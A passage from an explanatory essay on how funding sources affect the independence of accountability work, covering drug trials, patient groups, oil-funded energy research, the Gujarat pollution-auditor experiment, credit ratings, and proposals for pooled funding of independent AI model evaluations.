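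We can't credit registration with all of the improvement, because attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results. Compliance with that law was below half by one estimate that Oostrom cites, and regulators had never fined anyone for breaking it. A register shows when a trial's results are missing, but someone still has to make the company produce them. Likewise, if an AI company had to register every evaluation it commissioned, readers would at least know when a clean report was one of five, but someone would still have to make the company release the other four.

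### Patient groups and the companies that fund them

Patient groups are the closest medical counterpart to AI accountability organizations. They represent people with a disease, advise regulators and campaign over the price and availability of drugs, and many take money from the companies that make those drugs. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies of such funding, nearly all from high-income countries. The share of groups that took industry money ranged from 20 per cent in one study to 83 per cent in another, and the results varied too much to average.

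Patient groups that take drug company money vary in how much they depend on it. In a US study of 594 funded groups, only 15 got a fifth or more of their funding from industry. In a much smaller European study, 13 groups got an average of 57 per cent of their funding from industry in 2008. A more recent review, *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, found that most groups do not depend on companies but a few rely on them heavily.

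In four studies published between 2008 and 2012, only 27 per cent of patient groups funded by drug companies disclosed the funding on their websites. Of 246 British groups, only 14 published how much they had received, and four published what share of their income it was. Disclosure may have improved since, and it seems to depend heavily on whether anyone requires it. At meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration, 20 of 22 funded groups declared their industry ties. In a consultation by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, none of nine did. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the difference to the agencies' disclosure rules.

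Only four studies examined whether patient groups' positions matched their funders' interests. The consultation in which no group disclosed industry funding was about guidelines to reduce harm from opioid painkillers. Of the 17 groups without industry funding, 15 supported the recommendations, compared with four of the nine funded by opioid manufacturers. If funding and position were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about three times in 100.

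A European survey asked patient groups about a proposal to let drug companies give patients more information about their products. All six funded groups supported a larger role for companies, and none of the five unfunded groups did. But the funded groups evidently did not endorse everything a drug company might want. Only about one in six supported broadcast advertising, close to the one in five among the unfunded groups.

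The other two studies are less informative. One found that 110 of 147 groups (75 per cent) opposing a plan to cut drug costs in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had received industry money. It did not compare them with groups that supported the plan, and 75 per cent may be close to the normal rate among American patient groups. The other study examined the information for women about the possible harms of breast screening on 16 groups' websites. Funded groups covered an average of 3.7 of the 17 items on a checklist and unfunded groups covered 10, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant.

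Fabbri and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality, and they point out that companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them. In a Dutch study, 36 of 96 groups said that drug companies had contacted them in the previous two years, sometimes to ask them to promote a drug or distribute an article about one. The study doesn't show how many groups agreed to these requests. Companies can also influence groups through their boards. In another study, 37 of 104 large US patient groups had at least one executive from a drug, device or biotechnology company on the board.

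### Cochrane's refusal of company sponsorship

None of this research measures how refusing company money affects a patient group. Cochrane is a clearer case of refusal, although it reviews research and does not campaign. Between 2003 and 2005 it debated whether drug companies should be allowed to fund its reviews, then banned all commercial sponsorship of them.

Cochrane has been influential despite the ban. The SPIRIT guideline, for example, bases its guidance about industry funding on the review by Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane's reviews also score well on quality. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, ten Cochrane reviews had a median quality score of 7, compared with 3 for the other meta-analyses with non-profit or no support and 2 for those with industry support. Most of Cochrane's advantage seems to come from its methods, since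 other reviewers without company money did much worse.

The same study is only weak evidence that refusing money changes a review's recommendations. Of the industry-supported meta-analyses, 4 of 10 recommended the new drug without reservations, compared with 4 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yank and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of eight Cochrane reviews with eight matched industry-sponsored ones, in which the industry reviews were more likely to recommend the drug. That comparison could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of Cochrane's methods either.

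Cochrane can also refuse industry money more easily than an organization that runs trials could, because a review needs researchers' time and access to published work, while a trial needs patients, doctors and often the company's drug. But Cochrane's reviewers still depend on the trials that companies pay for and choose to publish. If a company has withheld its worst results, a reviewer who has never taken its money can pool the remaining trials correctly and still overstate how well the drug works.

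## Energy research centres and environmental groups funded by oil and gas

Researchers can compare the numerical results of drug trials across funders, but accountability organizations more often produce policy reports and campaigns, where bias is harder to measure. Oil and gas companies have paid for both reports and campaigns, at leading universities and at the largest environmental advocacy group in the United States.

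### University energy centres and natural gas

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) used software to look for bias in policy reports by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, they collected 1,706 reports from 2009 to 2020, containing more than a million sentences. Such reports have been the subject of US Senate hearings, though most are never peer reviewed.

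Almond and colleagues classed three centres as heavily funded by fossil fuel companies: Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the MIT Energy Initiative and Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy. They compared how these three and the other 23 centres viewed natural gas, which all the major fossil fuel companies produce. Gas causes less local pollution than coal when it burns, but it is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. It was therefore open to debate whether gas helps or delays the move away from fossil fuels, and the funders had a stake in the answer.

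The software, VADER, adds up the positive and negative points assigned to the words in a sentence and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1. At the three centres, sentences that mentioned natural gas scored higher than those that mentioned renewable sources such as wind and hydropower. The sentences on gas were as positive as those in publications of the American Gas Association, which exists to promote it. At the other centres, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas.

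The three centres were also more positive in sentences that named a company that funded them. This doesn't necessarily show bias, because a sentence thanking a company for its support would also score as positive.

Almond and colleagues had to rely on what the centres disclosed, and many disclosed nothing about their funders. Some of the 23 may therefore have taken fossil fuel money without reporting it. If the money makes a centre friendlier to gas, hidden funding would make the measured gap between the two groups smaller than the true one. The three centres also attracted criticism partly because they were more open than others, though only 23 per cent of their reports acknowledged any funder.

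### What a favourability score can show

The most detailed criticism is *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025), by Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, a Columbia economist. Bordoff has an obvious conflict of interest, but readers can check most of the objections themselves. One is that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. In their test, VADER gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a strongly positive score of 0.735.

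Part of that score comes from the word "natural". VADER's list gives "happy" 2.7 points and "natural" 1.5, and the software converts a total of x points to x/√(x² + 15), which for 4.2 points is 0.735. The word "natural" therefore raises the score of every sentence about natural gas, whatever its author thinks of the fuel. A sentence with no other word on the list would score 0.36, and VADER's own standard counts anything above 0.05 as positive. This explains why plain statements of fact, such as one about how many buildings use gas for heating, scored as favourable.

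This bonus makes comparisons between gas and other energy sources less reliable. It can't by itself explain why three centres scored higher on gas than the other 23, because all 26 receive it.

Bordoff and Heal also examined the 1,556 passages about natural gas that the software had extracted from the Columbia centre's reports. About a third were fragments such as parts of tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80 per cent of these as positive. Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT whether each passage was positive, neutral or negative about gas. It rated 24 per cent as positive, compared with VADER's 68 per cent, and rated 65 per cent as neutral and 11 per cent as negative. This is good evidence that the centre's reports were less favourable to gas than VADER's ratings suggested. But Bordoff and Heal ran this test only on Columbia's passages. If ChatGPT rated 10 per cent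 of the other centres' passages as positive, the difference between Columbia and those centres would still need explaining.

The choice of comparison groups may explain some of the difference. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal object that their centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the others concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report on Russian pipelines will discuss gas differently from a report on methane leaks, whoever pays for it. They add that the less fossil-funded centres were more favourable towards oil than the three fossil-funded ones. This is some evidence against the idea that funders bought goodwill, since most of them earn far more from oil than from gas. Companies may have cared more about gas, though, because its place in climate policy was still disputed.

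Tone, however well measured, can't show whether a report is biased. A report that favours gas may be right that it has replaced coal and cut emissions, while a report with a neutral tone may leave out gas leaks. Finding bias would require checking the reports' claims against the evidence, or comparing a centre's work on the same subject before and after a large gift. Almond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence. The association they found deserves a better test, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparisons of identical drugs in trials with different funders.

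### Columbia's decision not to refuse

In June 2026 a faculty committee at Columbia recommended against banning fossil fuel money for research (Columbia University, 2026). The committee took no side in the dispute over VADER. It argued that researchers need money to study what they choose, so restricting their sources of funding would restrict their academic freedom. It also thought that separating good fossil fuel companies from bad ones was impractical. Of the 181 people who answered its survey, about half opposed accepting the money and 43 per cent would accept it, most of them with conditions.

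Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026) adds that the committee found no conclusive evidence of undue influence. This finding offers limited reassurance because the committee interviewed people and read existing studies but did not analyse the centre's output itself.

A ban would have cost Columbia as a whole very little, since fossil fuel companies supplied about 0.1 per cent of its sponsored research funding and 3 per cent of gifts for research and other academic work. It would have hurt the energy centre, which got roughly 15 per cent of its funding from these companies in the 2025 financial year. The MIT Energy Initiative would lose far more from a ban. It has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45 per cent of it from oil and gas companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’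 Across Academia*. If funding leads to more favourable writing, MIT's reports should be more favourable to gas than Columbia's, which would be worth checking.

The committee judged general gifts riskier than grants for particular projects. This is surprising because in drug trials a funder's control over a study seemed to matter more than its payment, and a company has less say over a paper when it gives to a centre's general budget than when it commissions the paper. But Columbia reviews project grants individually for conflicts of interest, and the resulting papers usually name the funder, while a general gift goes into a common budget and is harder to trace to a particular paper. The centre also has a reason to worry about the next gift whatever it publishes. The committee therefore wants the centre to state on its home page that it takes fossil fuel money, and to link every paper to the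 details.

Other universities have gone further. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) reports that Princeton refused grants from 90 coal and tar sands companies in 2022 and that Cambridge temporarily stopped accepting donations from fossil fuel companies in March 2024. Princeton has since reversed some of its restrictions.

### BP and the choice of research

If a company chooses which solutions researchers study, the tone of their work may not reveal its influence. BP donated $15 million to start Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative, whose best-known product is a 2004 paper on how to stabilize emissions, usually called "Wedges". The paper helped popularize carbon capture, the trapping of carbon dioxide from power stations and factories to store it underground. In June 2026 Drilled, a climate news outlet working with ProPublica, reported that BP executives had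 been deeply involved throughout the paper's creation. The researchers who wrote it deny that the company significantly shaped it, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’* (2026).

Drilled also reports that BP looked for researchers whose ideas for tackling climate change already left room for fossil fuels. If so, the researchers could have written exactly what they believed, and BP's money would still have given their approach an advantage over others. The tobacco industry's grants involved the same kind of selection, although carbon capture is relevant to the problem, unlike the tobacco-funded research on keeping birds as pets.

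Some companies did more than choose sympathetic researchers. ProPublica and Drilled's *Carbon Captured*, an overview of the same investigation, states that corporate funders at leading universities paid researchers' salaries, kept offices on campus and in some cases could veto projects. Companies reply that they are supporting innovation and needed science, and universities say their safeguards preserve academic independence. Even an unused veto is hard to reconcile with that independence, because researchers will avoid proposing projects they expect the company to reject.

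A broader analysis, *Investigating fossil-fuel industry funded climate research*, used software to sort more than 100,000 papers from 2014 to 2024 by topic and funder. Research with fossil fuel funding focused more on carbon capture and hydrogen. Companies may have steered researchers towards those topics, or researchers already working on them may have approached the companies.

*How elite universities got tangled up in politics and petroleum* (Yoder, 2026) describes an argument by the geographer Noel Healy and colleagues. They contend that half a century of corporate donors demanding a say in research weakened universities' defences, which made it easier for the Trump administration to use federal funding as leverage over them. The two kinds of pressure are similar, but the administration's leverage came from universities' dependence on federal money, and they would have depended on that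 money even without oil company donations.

There is little research on oil and gas funding of energy research centres and environmental groups. Maynooth University's *New study reveals fossil fuel industry's deep ties to universities* describes a 2024 literature review that found roughly 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on sponsorship and conflicts of interest, seven of which mentioned fossil fuels. Research is scarce partly because universities are secretive about their funding.

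### The Sierra Club's gas money

The Sierra Club campaigns and lobbies, so it more closely resembles groups that press for rules on AI. Between 2007 and 2010 it took more than $26 million from subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest US gas producers, and from people connected with the company. According to a *TIME* report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, most of the money came from the company's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and it helped pay for Beyond Coal, the club's campaign against coal power.

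The club wanted to close coal-fired power stations, and Chesapeake, a gas company, stood to gain customers when they closed. Chesapeake could therefore fund sincere and effective criticism of coal without asking the club to change what it said. An AI company could likewise fund honest criticism of a competitor's models.

Local Sierra Club members wanted the national organization to oppose fracking, in which companies force fluid into underground rock to release gas. In Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), a local account of the dispute, members recall that most of the national board knew very little about the subject. The few officers who knew about it said that tough regulation could deal with the risks and that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel" between coal and renewables.

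Michael Brune learned of Chesapeake's donations to the Sierra Club soon after becoming its executive director in 2010. In the club's *Clean Energy*, Brune writes that the board quickly ended the donations and rewrote its gift policy, on the principle that the club could not take money from an industry it needed to change. The club says it also turned down another $30 million. But Chesapeake told the Washington Free Beacon that the two sides had "mutually agreed" to end the funding (*Clean Energy Gets Dirty*).

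Ending the donations did not immediately change the club's position. CounterPunch (2012) reports that Lisa Wright, a committee member of a chapter in upstate New York, resigned in May 2011 because the club still wanted to regulate fracking rather than prohibit it. The donations had stopped by then, so they can't have been the only reason for the policy. The club's leaders may have believed that gas was the lesser evil, or they may have kept habits formed while the club was receiving the money. By June 2012 the club had a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. Its leaders had also been hearing from scientists and local chapters about the dangers of drilling, so that evidence may have contributed as much to the change as the loss of the donor did.

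Refusing the money also did little for the club's reputation at the time, because the public did not know it had ever accepted any. *TIME* revealed the donations on 2 February 2012, about two years after they ended. Corporate Crime Reporter, which was pursuing the same story, accuses the club of trying to mislead its members about the money two days earlier. *Not so strange bedfellows* (Adams, 2012) reported that week that some longtime members felt betrayed. They had reason to object to both the money and the secrecy, but the secrecy prevented them from judging the club's position on gas when it mattered.

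The Sierra Club lost less income than the $30 million it rejected. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave $50 million to its Beyond Coal campaign, according to *CEO of Chesapeake Energy to Be Questioned About $26 Million Gift* (2012), a press release from the National Center for Public Policy Research, a critic of the club. A famous campaign with a billionaire donor could afford to turn Chesapeake down, but a small group without such a donor might have had to close its campaign.

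### Campaigning from outside and measuring from inside

Campaign groups can put pressure on a company without its permission. Greenpeace, which accepts no money from companies or governments, forced Shell in 1995 to abandon its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Its activists occupied the buoy, and Shell gave in after protests and boycotts in Europe. Greenpeace's financial independence left it free to confront Shell but did not prevent it from greatly overestimating how much oil was left on board, an error for which it later apologized to the company.

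Outsiders can measure some things without a company's help. Almond and colleagues credit satellites with most of the improvement in estimates of methane leakage. A satellite can observe a gas field without the owner's permission and reveal that it leaks more than the company reports. But to find the faulty valve, or learn whether a release was an accident or routine maintenance, researchers usually need to take instruments onto the site and see the company's records, and the company can refuse.

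This is the best argument for working with companies, but access on a company's terms can distort a result. Suppose a company has 100 gas sites, of which 95 leak one tonne of methane a year and five leak 100 tonnes each, for a total of 595 tonnes. If the company lets researchers into only 20 well-run sites that leak one tonne each, they will estimate 100 tonnes for the whole company. Every measurement is correct, but the estimate is more than 80 per cent too low. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the sites at random themselves, or by checking the total from an aircraft or satellite.

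Researchers who need a company's cooperation do not necessarily need its money. A foundation or government can pay for instruments and staff while the company provides only access, much as METR examines AI companies' models without taking payment from them. The company can still withdraw access after an unwelcome result, but it cannot cut the researchers' salaries. Company money has also paid for valuable measurements. Columbia's committee notes that fossil fuel companies once funded the university's sampling of carbon dioxide in the oceans on an unprecedented scale, as well as basic modelling of the atmosphere. Refusing that money would have meant finding another funder or learning less about climate change.

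The case for accepting company money is much weaker for work that outsiders can do alone, such as analysing published reports, proposing laws or organizing a boycott. The Sierra Club needed only money from Chesapeake to campaign against coal. Someone who wants to know which valves leak, or how an unreleased AI model behaves, needs the company to give them access.

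## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, choosing at random which factories would lose the power to pick and pay their own pollution auditors. The random choice avoided the selection problem that complicates the research on tobacco, drugs and gas. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

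### Auditors hired by the factory

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the regulator.

The scheme had safeguards that would seem credible in an AI company's policy. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors for filing false reports and close factories that failed to submit an audit.

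Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and both auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings.

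### The four changes

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. 233 plants were randomly assigned to new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for work.

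In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. The researchers funded the pool with money they had raised for the study, and the plants contributed nothing.

### More truthful audits and less pollution

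The colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old rules and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (fine solid particles in the air), but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have favoured readings that met the limit but were not low enough to raise suspicion.

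Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

This result is much easier to interpret than a funding effect in drug trials because plants were assigned to the new rules at random. Cleaner plants, or plants with more honest owners, could not choose them, so the two groups should have differed only by chance at the start. More honest auditors could still have volunteered for the new system, but some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

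Those firms still took fees from some factories while reporting more truthfully on others, so the terms of each audit affected their honesty even though they had not refused industry money.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that promotes such experiments, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

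The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants also risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

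### How much credit payment deserves

The experiment made several changes at once, and its sample was too small to test each one separately, so it can't show what paying auditors from a pool would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have achieved much. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, whoever paid the bill. An auditor on a generous fixed fee could keep inventing readings if they didn't expect anyone to repeat the measurements.

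There is some evidence that the bonuses helped. When they began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after adjustment for earlier trends. The most likely explanation is that auditors were still understating pollution in 2009, even with random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements. But this evidence compares years, not randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed at the same time.

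An AI evaluator that refuses company fees adopts at most one of the four changes. The company can still decide whether to give it access, and usually nobody repeats its tests.

Gujarat made a version of the new system permanent in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, but the factories pay for the audits again, at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. The scheme also provides for experts to recheck the auditors' work, according to *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL reports no test of whether the permanent scheme works as well as the experiment did. If it does, that would suggest that a company's power to choose its auditor and bargain over the fee does more harm than the payment itself.

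### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings offer a less rigorous test of whether it matters who pays. Companies that issue bonds now usually pay agencies to rate them, but agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

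S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why S&P caught up. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, which makes the conflict of interest a convincing explanation.

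However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the change, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, and it interprets the higher ratings as more informative. One possible reason is that companies tell more to agencies they hire. If so, banning issuer fees would remove a source of information as well as a source of bias. AI evaluators who refuse fees also risk losing information.

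Investors have interests too, since those who already own a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that clients' positions bias the ratings they pay for, although less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and finds that neither arrangement was reliably stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

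A rating agency with different funding may also improve its competitors' work. S&P's ratings of a company responded more closely to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it (Xia 2014, *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*). Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But if the effect is real, an AI organization that refuses company money may make other evaluators more careful, because they expect someone to contradict them. Judging the organization only by its own reports would miss that part of its value.

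Such a competitor needs paying customers. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents an economic model in which investor-paid ratings do not come to dominate the market, partly because some investors benefit from them without paying. This problem would be worse in AI, where most of the public benefits from a safety test.

### Proposals for a common fund in AI

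Most proposals for pooled funding in AI would therefore collect the money from the companies and let someone else control it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, which pays Accenture to evaluate it, has said pooled or government money would be better.

In a July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a voluntary fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

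The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose has more of the features tested in Gujarat. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting detailed plans. An independent committee would oversee the awards, using rotation or competition when several bidders qualified. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

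Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for accuracy. That seems sensible for now. The Gujarat researchers could check accuracy by comparing two readings of the same pollutant, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because they prompt it differently. AI tests should be easier to check than chimney readings in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the version the first team tested.

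In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the third proposal, a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA-style proposals assume industry funding. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes letting companies pay for shared testing tools but using only non-industry money to define what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the testing.

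Suppose four companies spend $50 billion, $25 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion a year on developing AI. A levy of 0.05 per cent on that spending would raise $25 million, $12.5 million, $7.5 million and $5 million, or $50 million in all. Running the fund would take 4 per cent, leaving $48 million. If each assessment cost $2 million and one in five were repeated at the same price, the fund could pay for 20 assessments and four repeats a year.

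That might not be enough. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average gap of about two months between a leading company's model releases. At that rate, four companies would release about 24 models a year, and the fund could not assess every model even once. Doubling the levy to 0.1 per cent would solve that problem at a trivial cost to the companies.

### Assessors, control and the duty to pay

Money would not immediately produce more assessors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the new system needed. Kalkar and colleagues describe the supply of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. If only two teams can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, random assignment can only choose between those two, and each may end up checking the other. Kalkar and colleagues would spend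 part of the fund on training and new entrants, but that will take time.

Companies that can't choose their assessor may try to influence whoever does. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both companies and evaluators from governing the fund. Koivula and Tlaie's plan is more open to industry influence. Its administrator would take advice from industry as well as civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Giving outsiders a majority may not prevent the problem. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that public members' changing conflicts of interest can lead the board to depart from the public's priorities. Capture would also do more damage in a pooled system than in an ordinary market, because a company that controlled the only fund could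 influence every evaluator at once.

A voluntary fund is also vulnerable to companies leaving. In the invented example, losing the largest company would halve income to $25 million, enough for ten assessments and two repeats. That company could threaten to leave to get gentler treatment, even though it has no say over who tests its models.

A legal duty to pay would remove that threat. Kalkar and colleagues point to two American precedents. Public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. The drug fees are the closer match because public companies still hire their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues also list eight AI auditing measures that US lawmakers had passed or proposed by October 2026, but don't mention a mandatory fee like these in any of them.

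Even a compulsory levy would not guarantee access. A court had ordered Gujarat's audit scheme, yet about three in ten plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI do not use non-public information as extensively as is standard in more established industries. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting several years of funding and access to unreleased models in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

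## How readers judge research when they know who paid

Refusing company money could make an organization more believable even if its findings stayed the same. Researchers test this by showing people the same study with different funders named and asking how much they believe it. They assign the funders at random, so the results can't be explained by companies tending to fund friendly researchers.

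### Doctors reading about drug trials

In the best-known of these experiments, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to read abstracts for trials of three invented drugs. Each abstract described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, and named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

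Doctors in one study had more confidence in the rigorous trials. But naming a company as the funder lowered their opinion of a trial's rigour, their confidence in its results and their willingness to prescribe the drug, according to a summary by NEJM. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

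Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the effect. The company-funded abstracts also listed financial ties to industry for the lead author, so the doctors were not reacting to the funding alone. The doctors knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosure, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions. Someone who knows that will look for the funder's name and may answer as they think a careful doctor should.

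Two European experiments that hid their purpose found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one abstract each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials. The doctors' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.2 points higher when the abstract named the company than when it named neither the company nor the authors' ties (95 per cent confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). It was 0.4 points lower when the abstract named both. Either difference could be due to chance. The experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect, so a moderate loss of confidence remains possible. Doctors who saw no funder may also have assumed that a company had paid.

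Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 393 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists distrusted company funding in general. When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, they gave the idea an average of 8.0 out of 10.

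The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that funding affects readers' judgments mainly when something draws their attention to it. An AI accountability organization that refuses company money may therefore gain little credibility with people who skim its reports, but more in a public dispute about who is independent.

There is also non-experimental evidence. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz and colleagues (2023) found that experts were less likely to recommend medical articles to family doctors if the authors had disclosed a conflict. Barrios and colleagues put the reduction at 7 to 16.5 per cent. Leuz and colleagues also found that when a change in a journal's policy led authors to disclose a conflict, citations to their earlier articles fell, although those articles had not changed.

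### Partners, fees and the right to review

A company can try to reassure the public by bringing a university or charity into a project. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested whether this works through online experiments with 526 and 627 Americans. Each person read about a planned study of trans fats or genetically modified grain, whose partners were some combination of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning charity. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly they expected the partners to behave, including whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings.

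Including Kellogg's as a partner lowered the rating of perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the trans fat experiment and 0.73 in the grain experiment. Including the charity raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points, which offset less than half of the loss. Neither the university nor the government agency made a clear difference. In a follow-up, 69 per cent of people who read about a partnership with Kellogg's described the company as a problem, and 30 per cent thought that the other partners might keep it in check.

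Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's because students viewed it more favourably than similar companies, so a less popular company might have done worse. But Kellogg's was also helping to carry out the research, and people may object less to a company that only pays for it.

Barrios and colleagues compared different kinds of company involvement, which makes their study more useful for AI evaluators. They surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Each person read a finding, said how much they believed it, then learned about a possible conflict of interest and said how that changed their trust. A conflict reduced trust by 28 per cent on average, but some conflicts reduced it far more than others.

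| What people learned about the study | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author had received a $1 million consulting fee from an interested company | −44% |
| The study used a company's private data and favoured the industry | −27% |
| The study used a company's private data and went against the industry | −13% |
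| The company supplying the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
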